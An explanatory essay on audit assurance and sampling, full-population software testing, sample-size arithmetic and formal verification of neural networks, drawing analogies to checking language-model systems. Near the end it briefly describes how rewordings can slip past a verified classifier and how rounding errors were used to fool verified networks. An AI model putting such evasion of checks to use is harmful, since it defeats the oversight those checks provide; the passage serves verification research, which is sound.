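# Reasonable assurance and sampling: how much of a complex system an audit must check

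## What auditors mean by reasonable assurance

A financial audit is an independent examination of the accounts that a company's managers prepare. The auditor gathers evidence and signs an opinion on whether they follow the applicable accounting rules, which gives investors and lenders more reason to trust the accounts. The opinion covers the accounts as a whole, but a large company can record millions of transactions in a year, and the auditor will examine very few of them individually. For example, an auditor might pull sixty invoices to find out whether staff approved payments properly.

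Auditors call the confidence behind such an opinion reasonable assurance. They developed the idea over more than a century, partly through court cases, and added a good deal of statistics to it. People who test machine-learning systems have a similar but harder problem, because nobody can list everything such a system might do.

### A high level without a number

*International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), issued by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), is the base text of the international auditing rules. It defines reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. An auditor reaches it by collecting enough good evidence to reduce audit risk, the chance of giving a favourable opinion on accounts that are materially wrong, to "an acceptably low level".

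ISA 200 does not put a figure on "acceptably low". The explanatory notes in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), the edition from Ireland's audit regulator, describe assessing these risks as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. Some auditors multiply estimated risks together as a planning aid, but the result is only as reliable as the estimates.

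The other half of the definition is materiality. A misstatement is any difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, whether from error or fraud. It is material if, alone or together with other misstatements, it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Materiality depends on the nature of the item as well as its size, so a small misstatement might be material if it hides a loan to a director.

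Suppose a company reports a profit of £20 million, and the auditor judges that errors adding up to £1 million would change an investor's decision. The accounts could then contain several hundred wrong entries, with a combined effect of £600,000, and still deserve a favourable opinion because they would be free from material misstatement. Under ISA 200, the auditor is not responsible for finding errors that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole. According to AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' institute, an audit generally evaluates whether an amount is "substantially correct".

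Lawyers and accountants had made the same distinction earlier. In *Accountants' Legal Responsibility*, Levy (1954) told American practitioners that an auditor does not insure, guarantee or warrant management's figures, and is responsible only for the opinion and the work behind it. Levy also quoted a 1908 lecture by the accountant J. E. Sterrett, who described a large corporation's balance sheet as "an expression of an honest and intelligent opinion", because nobody could prove it with mathematical accuracy. If the accounts are partly opinion, an audit of them can hardly be more certain than they are.

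Limited assurance is a lower level of confidence than reasonable assurance, and it is easiest to recognise by how the report words its conclusion. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* compares the two forms. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives a positive conclusion, for example that the information follows the stated criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner gives a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the information breaks those criteria. Someone who had looked only briefly could truthfully write the negative conclusion, so a reader needs to know how much work supports it. Neither type of engagement provides absolute assurance, which would be certainty.

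### Why certainty is out of reach

Selective testing is the obvious obstacle to certainty, but an auditor who checked every entry would still fall short of it.

One difficulty is that accounts depend on estimates. The value of a machine today depends on how many more years managers expect it to run, and the value of the money customers owe depends on who they think will fail to pay. More than one estimate may be acceptable, and as IAASA acknowledges in its notes, extra audit work cannot remove that variability. The auditor can assess whether an estimate is reasonable, but has no true figure to compare it with.

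Most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. An invoice is good evidence of a purchase, but someone may have forged it. Managers may leave out information, deliberately or by accident, so the auditor cannot be sure of having seen everything. Auditors have no power of search and no special training in authenticating documents. Fraud makes these problems worse, particularly when senior managers commit it or several people collude, because the people who produce the evidence are then trying to mislead the auditor.

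Time and money also limit the assurance an audit can give. Readers want the opinion at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable period, because accounts become less useful as they age. For all these reasons, a material error found after the audit does not by itself show that the auditor did the job badly.

*Selected Issues in Relation to Financial Statement Audits* (2007), which the European accountants' federation (FEE) wrote for the European Commission, ranks these limits from highest to lowest. Absolute assurance is at the top. An auditor with unrestricted access to information would have less than that, because the accounts depend on forecasts. The assurance an auditor can actually obtain is lower still. Reasonable assurance is lower again, because each extra piece of evidence adds less than the one before and eventually costs more than it is worth.

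FEE concluded from this that "high" can only mean high relative to what is obtainable, which differs from one part of the accounts to another. An auditor can be much surer of a bank balance than of the value of a lawsuit that has not yet reached court. If the parts are independent, assurance about the whole cannot exceed assurance about the least certain part. FEE therefore wanted standard-setters to qualify the word "high" wherever they used it. FEE had a motive for lowering expectations, because it represented a profession that gets the blame when companies collapse. But its argument about estimates holds up regardless, and it means that two favourable opinions in identical words can rest on quite different degrees of confidence.

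### The cost of checking everything

An auditor cannot be certain, but still has to justify checking only sixty invoices out of sixty thousand. The PCAOB, the US board that oversees audits of listed companies, addresses this in paragraph .07 of its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. The justification depends on weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that could follow from a wrong decision based on a sample. If these factors do not justify accepting some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything, which the board regards as seldom necessary.

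If checking an invoice takes ten minutes, checking sixty takes ten hours. Checking a million takes about 167,000 hours, or more than eighty people working full time for a year, and that covers only one test of one type of record.

This argument is weaker when checking is cheap, as when a computer can compare every payment with every order overnight, or when the harm from one missed item is very large. Auditors must also still do difficult work. Under IAASA's notes, difficulty, time or cost is no valid reason to omit a procedure that has no alternative or to accept unpersuasive evidence. This is in slight tension with FEE's account, in which cost helps to define how much assurance is reasonable. The two are consistent if persuasive evidence is the minimum and the auditor considers cost only when deciding how far to go beyond it.

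Auditors were testing samples long before anyone wrote this justification down. Pixley wrote in his 1881 textbook that a thorough audit should examine all of a company's transactions, and the tenth edition, in 1910, kept that instruction. But auditors held a range of views. In a passage from his 1892 textbook, quoted in Maltby and Chandler's history *Auditing*, Dicksee described some who thought their duty ended with comparing the balance sheet to the books and others who wanted to trace every transaction to its source.

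*Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* (Chandler, 1996) describes two English Court of Appeal decisions that appeared to settle the question. The first, in 1895, concerned the London and General Bank (Levy reprints the judgment). The bank's auditor had told its directors in 1892 that its loans were in a grave state. He certified to the shareholders only that the value of the assets was "dependent upon realisation", which told them almost nothing. The court held him liable for that year's dividend, which the bank had paid out of capital because it had no real profits. It did not hold him liable for the previous year's dividend, which was also improper, because the evidence did not show that he had known, or ought to have known, how bad things were.

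The second case came a year later. The manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill had exaggerated the company's stock of cotton and yarn for four years running. The auditors took the stock figure from a summary the manager had signed, and checked that the summary matched the accounts beneath it. If they had compared the opening stock, purchases and sales, they would have seen that the mill could not have had so much cotton. The court still cleared them. *The Duties of Auditors*, published in the Hawke's Bay Herald in July 1896, reported the court's reasoning that an auditor "is not an insurer" and owes reasonable care and skill, and that how much care is reasonable depends on whether anything ought to have aroused suspicion. That reasoning allows for an audit that does not check everything.

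Many early audits in the United States covered every transaction, according to AICPA's guide, but at the start of the twentieth century companies were growing too fast for that. An audit programme printed in the *Federal Reserve Bulletin* in 1917 told auditors to select "a few book items" of inventory. During the 1930s practitioners began to accept that they could test less where a company's own internal checks were strong, but they had no agreed way to decide how much less. In 1955 the institute published the sample sizes that several accountants had thought necessary for the same case-study company, and it found no clear pattern. A committee approved statistical sampling in 1962, and a full standard on sampling followed in 1981. That standard included the same weighing of cost against harm that appears in paragraph .07 today.

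*From common sense to expertise* (Power, 1992) argues, in Maltby and Chandler's summary, that auditors had tested selectively for some thirty years before their textbooks took up scientific sampling, and that the theory served to rationalise a money-saving habit and make the profession look scientific. The 1955 study supports at least part of this, since accountants with a common method would not have differed so widely. The mathematics of sampling does not depend on why auditors adopted it, but the history is a reason to ask whether an auditor worked out a particular sample size from the risk or simply inherited it.

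### The vocabulary in one example

Suppose a company paid 10,000 supplier invoices last year and had a rule that a manager must approve each one before payment. An auditor wants to know whether staff followed the rule.

The population is the complete set of items the conclusion is about, here all 10,000 invoices. The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. Suppose it is the company's electronic payments file, which holds only 9,800 of the invoices because one branch kept its records on paper. A failure is an item that does not meet the stated criterion, here an invoice that went out for payment without approval. Auditors say "deviation" when a control has failed and "misstatement" when an amount is wrong. The tolerable rate is the highest failure rate in the population that the auditor could accept and still reach a favourable conclusion. If that rate is 5 per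 cent, the auditor could accept up to 500 unapproved invoices.

An auditor may be able to tolerate five hundred unapproved invoices because an unapproved invoice may still be a genuine bill that somebody recorded correctly, so the rate of wrong amounts will ordinarily be lower than the rate of missing approvals. The PCAOB's standard suggests a tolerable rate of 5 per cent or less if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it. If the auditor will also use other evidence, 10 per cent or more may be reasonable.

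The auditor draws sixty invoices at random and finds that a manager approved every one. The board's illustration uses these figures and allows the auditor to conclude that the risk of more than 5 per cent of all invoices lacking approval is acceptably low. If exactly 5 per cent lacked approval, a random sample of sixty would still contain only approved invoices about 5 times in 100. This is an example of sampling risk, the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the auditor would reach by checking every item in the same way. Sampling risk shrinks as the sample grows.

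The words "in the same way" matter, because an auditor can check every item and still be wrong. Nonsampling risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling. The paper invoices are one source of it. Suppose 392 of the 9,800 invoices in the electronic file lack approval, which is 4 per cent and within the limit, and suppose nobody at the branch ever approved anything. The company then has 592 failures in 10,000, or 5.9 per cent, and the control fails the auditor's own test. Examining the whole electronic file would not reveal it. PCAOB's standard has a similar case: writing to customers to confirm the debts in the ledger will never uncover debts that nobody entered there. (The board has amended its paragraph on nonsampling risk with effect from 15 December 2026.)

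The checker can be another source of error. A checker who accepts any scribble as a signature, for example, might overlook half of the missing approvals. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, that person will see failures only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of a clean sample of sixty rises from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent. The sampling calculation on file would still show 5 per cent. The Kingston auditors also made this type of mistake. They checked the manager's summary against the accounts it summarised, and they could have repeated that check many times without learning how much cotton was in the mill.

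AICPA's guide says that no sampling method can measure nonsampling risk but, like PCAOB's standard, says that good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That may be true for careless checking, but for fraud it is hard to reconcile with IAASA's notes, which say that careful concealment can defeat ordinary procedures. A low figure for sampling risk is therefore useful only to the extent that the test itself was sound.

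The "5 times in 100" describes how often this method would let through a population exactly at the limit. It is not the chance that a particular unexamined invoice, say number 7,314, is unapproved. Nor is it the chance that the company's accounts are wrong, which depends on many other tests and judgements. In the signed opinion, the auditor judges the accounts as a whole, without guaranteeing any one entry or attaching a probability to it.

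### Accepting a bad population and rejecting a good one

A misleading sample can lead the auditor to accept a population whose error rate is above the tolerable rate, or to reject one whose rate is well within it. The standards call these the risks of incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection in tests of monetary amounts, and the risks of assessing control risk too low and too high in tests of controls, such as the invoice test.

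Auditors worry far more about wrongly accepting controls or accounts than about wrongly rejecting them. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international sampling standard, explains that wrongly accepting makes the audit less effective and is more likely to lead to an inappropriate opinion. Wrongly rejecting affects efficiency, because an auditor who thinks a good control has failed will do more work, but the extra evidence would ordinarily lead to the right answer. ISA 200 leaves wrong rejection out of its definition of audit risk, and IAASA's notes call the risk of wrongly reporting that a company's accounts are misstated "ordinarily insignificant".

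That may be true of the final opinion, but it is less true of the individual test. Woodhead (1997), in *The other audit risk*, objected that the risk model behind the British and American standards counted only wrong acceptance, although an auditor planning a test also risks wrong rejection. In the invoice example, two or more failures among sixty items may, under PCAOB's illustration, lead the auditor to conclude that the risk of a rate above the tolerable 5 per cent is too high. Yet if only 1 per cent of the invoices lacked approval, a random sample of sixty would still contain two or more of them about 12 times in 100. A company with that low rate is more likely to fail the test than a company right at the 5 per cent limit is to produce a sample with no failures. An auditor who wrongly rejects will spend more hours and probably discover the mistake, whereas nobody has a reason to look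 again after a wrong acceptance.

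## Deciding what to check in full and what to sample

An auditor testing the 10,000 supplier invoices can check all of them or a sample. Software allows a third method, a mathematical proof that a particular failure cannot occur for any input. Different parts of one system may call for different methods. In a payroll system, an auditor might check the pay of all nine directors and a sample of the other 4,000 employees, while a programmer proves that the tax routine can never return a negative amount.

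Sampling has a narrower meaning in auditing than in ordinary speech. XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, defines it as testing fewer than all the items in a population when every item has a chance of selection. An auditor who picks out the ten strangest-looking invoices is therefore not sampling. Those ten may well contain more errors than a random ten would, but the auditor can't use them to estimate the error rate in the rest.

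Some controls leave no records to sample. For example, a company may require one person to order goods and another to pay for them, but have no documents showing whether this happened. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, sampling generally does not apply to such a control, so the auditor has to watch people work and ask them questions.

### Large items first

Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor should individually examine any item for which accepting some sampling risk is not justified. The standard's example is an item whose error alone could equal or exceed the tolerable misstatement. Tolerable misstatement, the monetary equivalent of the tolerable rate, is the largest total error the auditor can accept in one account.

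Suppose 2,000 customers owe a company $10 million, and the tolerable misstatement is $200,000. Twelve of the customers each owe more than $200,000, for a total of $4 million. If one of those twelve debts is fictitious, the account is wrong by more than the auditor can accept. A random sample of sixty customers would leave out that debt 97 per cent of the time. The auditor therefore confirms all twelve and samples from the other 1,988 customers, who owe $6 million.

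The twelve are then outside the sampled population. Any error among them counts at its actual size, and the auditor cannot use it to estimate errors among the smaller debts. The auditor should also ordinarily set a lower tolerable misstatement for the sampled part than for the whole account, to leave room for errors elsewhere. If the tolerable misstatement for the smaller debts is $150,000, a debt of $170,000 may now need to be checked individually too. PCAOB suggests sorting the remaining items into similar groups, by size or by the controls they went through, which can reduce the number of checks.

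The rule can fail for understated items because the auditor usually sorts items by the amounts in the ledger. A debt of $500,000 that a clerk entered as $5,000 will be grouped with the items to sample instead of those to check in full. The standard refers to the size of the possible error, not the recorded amount, but the recorded amount is often all the auditor has when sorting.

A similar division can work for a machine-learning system if somebody can tell in advance which of its actions could do serious harm. A bank that lets a language model talk to customers and issue refunds could review every refund above $1,000 and only a sample of the conversations.

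### What one more check is worth

PCAOB gives no figures in its reasoning about cost and harm, but suppose each check costs $50 and a missed problem costs $1 million. The auditor believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the process has a problem, in which case 5 per cent of the items fail. Otherwise none do. A single failure in the sample exposes the problem and prevents the loss.

With no checking, the expected loss is 10 per cent of $1 million, or $100,000. If the problem exists, each randomly chosen item has a 95 per cent chance of looking fine, so the chance that *n* checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ. The total expected cost is therefore

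50*n* + 100,000 × 0.95ⁿ

Each extra check removes one twentieth of whatever expected loss remains. It is worth $50 only while more than $1,000 of expected loss remains, because a twentieth of $1,000 is $50. The remaining loss falls to $1,000 when 0.95ⁿ = 0.01, which gives *n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.95), or about 89.8. The ninetieth check saves $52.04 and is just worth making, while the ninety-first saves $49.44 and is not. (Treating *n* as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives 90.3.)

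Ninety checks cost $4,500 and leave an expected loss of $989, for a total of $5,489. If all ninety items pass, the chance that the problem exists falls from 10 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. The sixty checks in PCAOB's illustration would give a total of $7,607 here, and 150 checks would give $7,546. Any number of checks between 80 and 100 comes within about $170 of the minimum, which helps because nobody knows the 10 per cent figure precisely.

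The best number of checks grows much more slowly than the stakes:

| Cost of a missed problem | Expected loss with no checks | Cheapest number of checks | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | 45 | $3,244 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | 90 | $5,489 |
| $10 million | $1 million | 135 | $7,733 |
| $100 million | $10 million | 180 | $9,978 |

A loss ten times as large justifies only 45 more checks, because those checks make it about ten times less likely that the problem goes undetected. Even a trillion-dollar loss would justify only about 360 checks. Similarly, if the prior chance of a problem were 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, 45 fewer checks would be needed. Checking all 10,000 invoices would cost $500,000, five times the expected loss from doing nothing.

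That last figure is a reason to be suspicious of the model. It results from assuming that 5 per cent of the items fail, and a problem that common is easy to find. If the rate were 0.5 per cent, the optimum would be 460 checks, with a total expected cost of about $33,000.

Now suppose the possible problem is one disastrous invoice hidden among the 10,000, again with a 10 per cent chance that it exists. Each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching it, so each check saves an expected $10, less than the $50 it costs. If the disaster would cost $10 million, each check saves an expected $100, and the saving is the same for every invoice. Apart from a small saving if the auditor stops on finding it, the cheapest plan is to check nothing when the loss is below $5 million and everything when it is above, so sampling is never the cheapest choice. This is the economic case for examining large items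 one by one, because a clean sample of the others gives little assurance when a single item can do the damage.

The calculation also depends on who would lose the million dollars. If customers or strangers would bear nine-tenths of the loss, a company that counted only its own share would stop at 45 checks.

### Checking every record with software

The $50 pays for a person's time. A computer can compare two records for far less than a cent, so the auditor can afford to run that kind of test on every item.

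In a typical full-population test, software matches every payment to an order, a delivery record and an invoice. It compares the supplier, quantity and price, and lists any payment where they disagree. Other tests search for duplicate payments, or for employees who approved their own requests. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international auditing standards, has called such software "automated tools and techniques".

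IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) describes how the auditor should first decide what the data ought to look like and what would suggest an error. If the overall result is far from that expectation, the auditor may have misunderstood the business or set up the test badly, and may need to refine the test and rerun it. Once the result makes sense, the items that still suggest an error are "exceptions", and the auditor investigates them to find which are real errors.

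Checking every item with software can produce a great many exceptions. Suppose a company made a million payments and 1,000 of them were wrong. The software catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, or 900, but it also flags 2 per cent of the correct ones, perhaps because a supplier's name has two spellings. Those 19,980 false alarms bring the total to 20,880 exceptions, of which about 4 per cent are real errors. At ten minutes each, the exceptions would take an auditor 3,480 hours to check. That is far less than the 167,000 hours needed to check a million items by hand, but still well over a year and a half of one person's work.

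The IAASB allows the auditor to sample at this later stage, testing only some of the exceptions, if there is a reasonable basis for drawing conclusions about all of them. If the exceptions are mixed, the auditor can first divide them into similar groups. For example, many might share one date and have one cause. The IAASB also lists bad reasons for changing the settings so that the software flags fewer items: to save work, to produce the same number of exceptions as last year, or to compensate for data the auditor already knows is poor.

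The guidance also lets an auditor turn to other procedures on the original population, which some regulators thought was still too permissive. According to the IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), they feared that an auditor faced with a very long list of exceptions could ignore it and draw an ordinary sample because that was less work, and they objected that an auditor cannot "unsee" the results.

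The arithmetic supports the regulators' position. In the example above, a random sample of sixty has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one wrong payment if it is drawn from all one million payments, and about a 93 per cent chance if it is drawn from the exceptions. An auditor who samples from the full population therefore ignores most of what the software found. A sample from all payments might still be enough to show that fewer than 5 per cent of them are wrong. But if the average error is $5,000, the 1,000 wrong payments add up to $5 million, which could easily be material.

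Full-population testing removes sampling risk for the comparison it makes, but nonsampling risk remains, as paragraph .11 of the PCAOB's standard recognises. Suppose an employee invents a supplier and then enters the order, the delivery record and the invoice. All three records agree, so the software passes the payment every time the auditor runs the test. An auditor who checks only sixty payments might detect the fraud by telephoning the supplier, if that payment is in the sample.

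The records themselves may be incomplete. To find bills that nobody entered, the PCAOB suggests checking a different source, such as cash the company paid out after the year end. For similar reasons, the IAASB still requires auditors to set performance materiality, a figure below materiality that leaves a margin for errors nobody finds or corrects. This applies even when software has processed every item in an account, since the test may address only some of the ways the account could be wrong.

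Auditors do not always check the software either. According to IAASB's catalogue, inspectors repeatedly found that auditors did not consistently consider whether the input data was relevant and reliable, whether the tool worked as designed, or whether its output served the purpose of the test. Smaller firms often buy their tools from suppliers who will not say much about how the tools work, and some firms avoid outside tools because they fear a regulator's questions.

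Checking every item with software can work better than sampling when the error leaves a trace in the data. If only 20 payments in a million are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 1 in 800 chance of including any of them, while software that catches 90 per cent of them will list about 18. IAASB's 2023 guidance says that manual and automated procedures can both be effective, and that in some circumstances the automated ones give more persuasive evidence. For some businesses, auditors may have little choice but to use automated procedures. People who spoke to the board gave the examples of cryptocurrency companies, online games and large banks' estimates of future loan losses.

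Better tools could also change what people mean by reasonable assurance. The official objective stays the same whichever method an auditor uses, but the IAASB recognises that investors may expect more once software can read every transaction. In May 2025 it gave the question low priority and planned to gather more information. That priority seems a little too low, given how far the cost of this kind of checking has fallen.

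### The 2026 drafts

In August 2026 the IAASB proposed new versions of three standards: ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, which compare figures with what the auditor would expect. Its members had approved the drafts unanimously in June, with public comment open until 15 December (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026). In its announcement, the IAASB (2026) said it chose a principles-based approach over a technology-specific one because technology changes so quickly. The drafts therefore give guidance on using software but do not tell auditors to replace samples with full-population tests.

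AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the Australian standard-setter, is the fullest short account of the proposals. They would replace the term "automated tools and techniques" with "technological tools" and add an appendix to ISA 500 on using them. Auditors would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, whereas now they only have to consider it. The draft names five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. It does not ask auditors to consider the authenticity of every document. The invented supplier's data would be complete and consistent and would pass a matching test, so the attribute that matters in that case is authenticity, which is hard to judge from within a database.

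Under ISA 330, substantive procedures, which test directly for wrong amounts, *comprise* tests of individual items and analytical procedures. The draft would change "comprise" to *include*, which would leave room for techniques that fit neither category. The categories have caused trouble because auditors often cannot tell which one a piece of data analysis belongs to.

The draft of ISA 520 covers checking a total without looking at its parts. For example, an auditor can calculate that 400 flats rented at $1,000 a month should bring in $4.8 million a year, and compare that figure with the accounts. Under the draft, the prediction would have to be precise enough to detect a misstatement. The auditor would also have to set a limit, no higher than performance materiality, and investigate any difference beyond it.

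The draft ISA 330 would also change what auditors may leave unchecked. Today they must perform some substantive procedures on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, whatever the risk. The draft would remove that rule and let tests of controls be the whole response to some lower risks, provided the controls reduce those risks to an acceptably low level. In exchange, auditors would have to evaluate near the end of the audit whether the evidence is sufficient. XRB's *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026) expects auditors to write more justification when they do no substantive work on a material item because they found no risk in it. But if they misjudge that risk, they will have no direct test of the item that could reveal the mistake, so extra documentation is a weaker safeguard than even a small sample.

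Auditors have often tested an automated control only once or a few times, reasoning that a program that works today will work the same way tomorrow. AUASB notes that the draft of ISA 330 includes new guidance on how emerging technologies might affect that consistency. If a company uses a language model to approve invoices, one correct approval is very weak evidence that the next will be correct. The standards would take effect at least 18 months after the board approves the final versions.

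### Inputs that nobody can list

Full-population testing works because a company has a finite list of things it did last year. But the population for a program is usually everything it might do, including on inputs nobody has entered yet.

Testing every possible input is sometimes manageable. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would finish them in a little over four seconds. If the function takes two such numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations and testing them all would take 585 years at the same rate, while three numbers would take about 2.5 trillion years.

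Most programs also store information about earlier events, so the order of events matters. If a shopping website offers 50 actions, there are about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten actions. Testing them all at a million per second would take roughly 3,000 years.

Software testers divide inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and try a few from each. This works well unless some members of a group behave differently from the rest. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a lookup table lacked five entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers, so a tester who tried a million random divisions would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding it. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

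Even the short prompts a language model could receive are too numerous to check in full. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has around 100,000 of them. That allows about 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, which is close to the number of atoms in the Earth, and about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. People routinely give current models far longer documents.

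Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to check. If only three tokens made sense at each step, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sensible prompts of 100 tokens. Even checking every prompt once would not reveal all of the system's behaviour, because software usually picks each token of the reply partly at random. The same prompt can produce a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow.

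### Proof in place of testing

A proof can cover inputs without listing them. If a program returns *x* + *x* for a whole number *x*, the result is 2*x*, which is always even, so nobody needs to test individual numbers.

Engineers use this approach when testing would be hopeless and an error would be expensive. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel made proof the main method of checking the part of a processor that does arithmetic. Arithmetic suits proof because everyone agrees on the right answer to a calculation such as a division.

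Neural networks are also arithmetic, on a larger scale. A network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes each sum through a simple function. One common function keeps the sum if it is positive and otherwise replaces it with zero. Verification software calculates the range of possible outputs for a whole region of inputs.

A very small network shows how. Two sensors each give a reading between 0 and 1, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the network measures how much they disagree. It has two hidden units, *a* and *b*, and an output *y*:

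*a* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*b* = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *a* + *b*

An engineer wants to be certain that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Testing every pair of readings in steps of 0.01 would take 10,201 checks and leave the points in between untested. Verification starts with the range of each reading, which is 0 to 1. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ then lies between −1 and 1, and *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum *y* therefore lies between 0 and 2.

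That bound is correct but too loose to settle the question. It allows *a* and *b* both to equal 1, which cannot happen, because *a* is 1 only when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and then *b* is 0. Splitting the region in two solves this problem. Where *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, *b* is 0 and *y* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. Where *x*₁ is smaller, *a* is 0 and *y* equals *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every possible pair of readings, so the engineer's claim that *y* never exceeds 1 is true. If the engineer had claimed that *y* never exceeds 0.9, the same search would have found a counterexample at *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0.

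Checking every case is difficult because 300 hidden units, each either on or off, could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of them by computing tighter ranges first and splitting only where a unit could be either on or off. They still sometimes run out of time and return no answer.

### How far verification reaches

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) applied the method to networks for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each of the 45 networks had 300 hidden units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. One property they checked was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved some properties, found an input that violated another, and ran out of time on several.

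Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The benchmarks for the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between these tools, ranged from those aircraft networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the properties checked on the larger networks are narrower. For the aircraft networks, a property can cover every encounter of a certain kind. For VGG-16, it covers only whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph can change the label, so a proof for one photograph does not extend to another. Researchers often repeat this kind of proof over a set of test pictures and report the share that pass. They are then sampling again, with a proof in place of each individual check.

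GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) studied tiny networks of the same type that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that used an understanding of how the network does the task. These proofs took much less computation than the exhaustive check but guaranteed a lower accuracy.

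Faster computers and better methods may extend these limits, but they will only help with properties that can be stated mathematically, such as "the output never exceeds 1.5". Nobody can state "the model never gives dangerous medical advice" that way, because whether advice is dangerous depends on who is asking and what they will do with it. One could train a second network to recognise dangerous advice and try to prove that the model never gives advice the second network flags. The proof would then cover only what that network flags, and the network would sometimes be wrong.

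The same problem appears in much simpler language tasks. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines small classifiers, including one that detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The software first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around those numbers. Most points in that region correspond to no sentence, and some rewordings of the question fall outside it, so a user may still find a wording that gets past the classifier even though the proof is valid.

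Proofs also carry a form of nonsampling risk. Verifiers often use exact arithmetic in their proofs, but computers round numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used the rounding errors to construct images that fooled networks a verifier had declared safe.

In a system that contains a language model, the ordinary software around the model is often the best candidate for proof. The bank from the earlier example could prove that its payment program never releases a refund above $1,000 without an employee's approval, whatever text the model produces. The program is short, the rule is clear, and the proof would hold for all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. It would not show whether the employee approves the right refunds, or whether the model gives customers accurate information about their accounts. To check those, the bank still needs a sample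 and has to decide how large to make it.

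## Working out how many items to check

Before they start, the auditor testing supplier invoices and the bank reviewing its customer conversations both need to know how many items to check. The sixty invoices in the earlier example come from a short probability calculation that also works for other limits. The auditor has to choose the tolerable rate and the allowed risk, which is the chance of drawing a favourable sample from a population whose failure rate equals the tolerable rate. Auditors often express the allowed risk as a confidence level, so a 5 per cent allowed risk is the same as 95 per cent confidence.

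### When every item must pass

Suppose a share *p* of invoices lack approval. An invoice picked at random then has a 1 − *p* chance of being approved. The chance that two random invoices are both approved is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that all *n* invoices in a random sample are approved is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The auditor plans to accept the control only if every invoice in the sample has its approval. If *p* is exactly the tolerable rate, that should happen no more often than the allowed risk, *a*:

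(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *a*

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and an allowed risk of 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 invoices. If the true failure rate is exactly 5 per cent, a sample of 58 would come out clean 5.1 per cent of the time, and a sample of 59 would come out clean 4.8 per cent of the time. A higher failure rate would make a clean sample less likely, so the auditor only has to plan for a population exactly at the limit. The sixty in the PCAOB's illustration is presumably 59 rounded up.

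| Tolerable rate | Sample at 90% confidence | Sample at 95% confidence | Sample at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The rule of three is a shortcut for the 95 per cent column. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, *n* is about 3/*p*. That gives 60 items for a limit of 5 per cent, 300 for 1 per cent and 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

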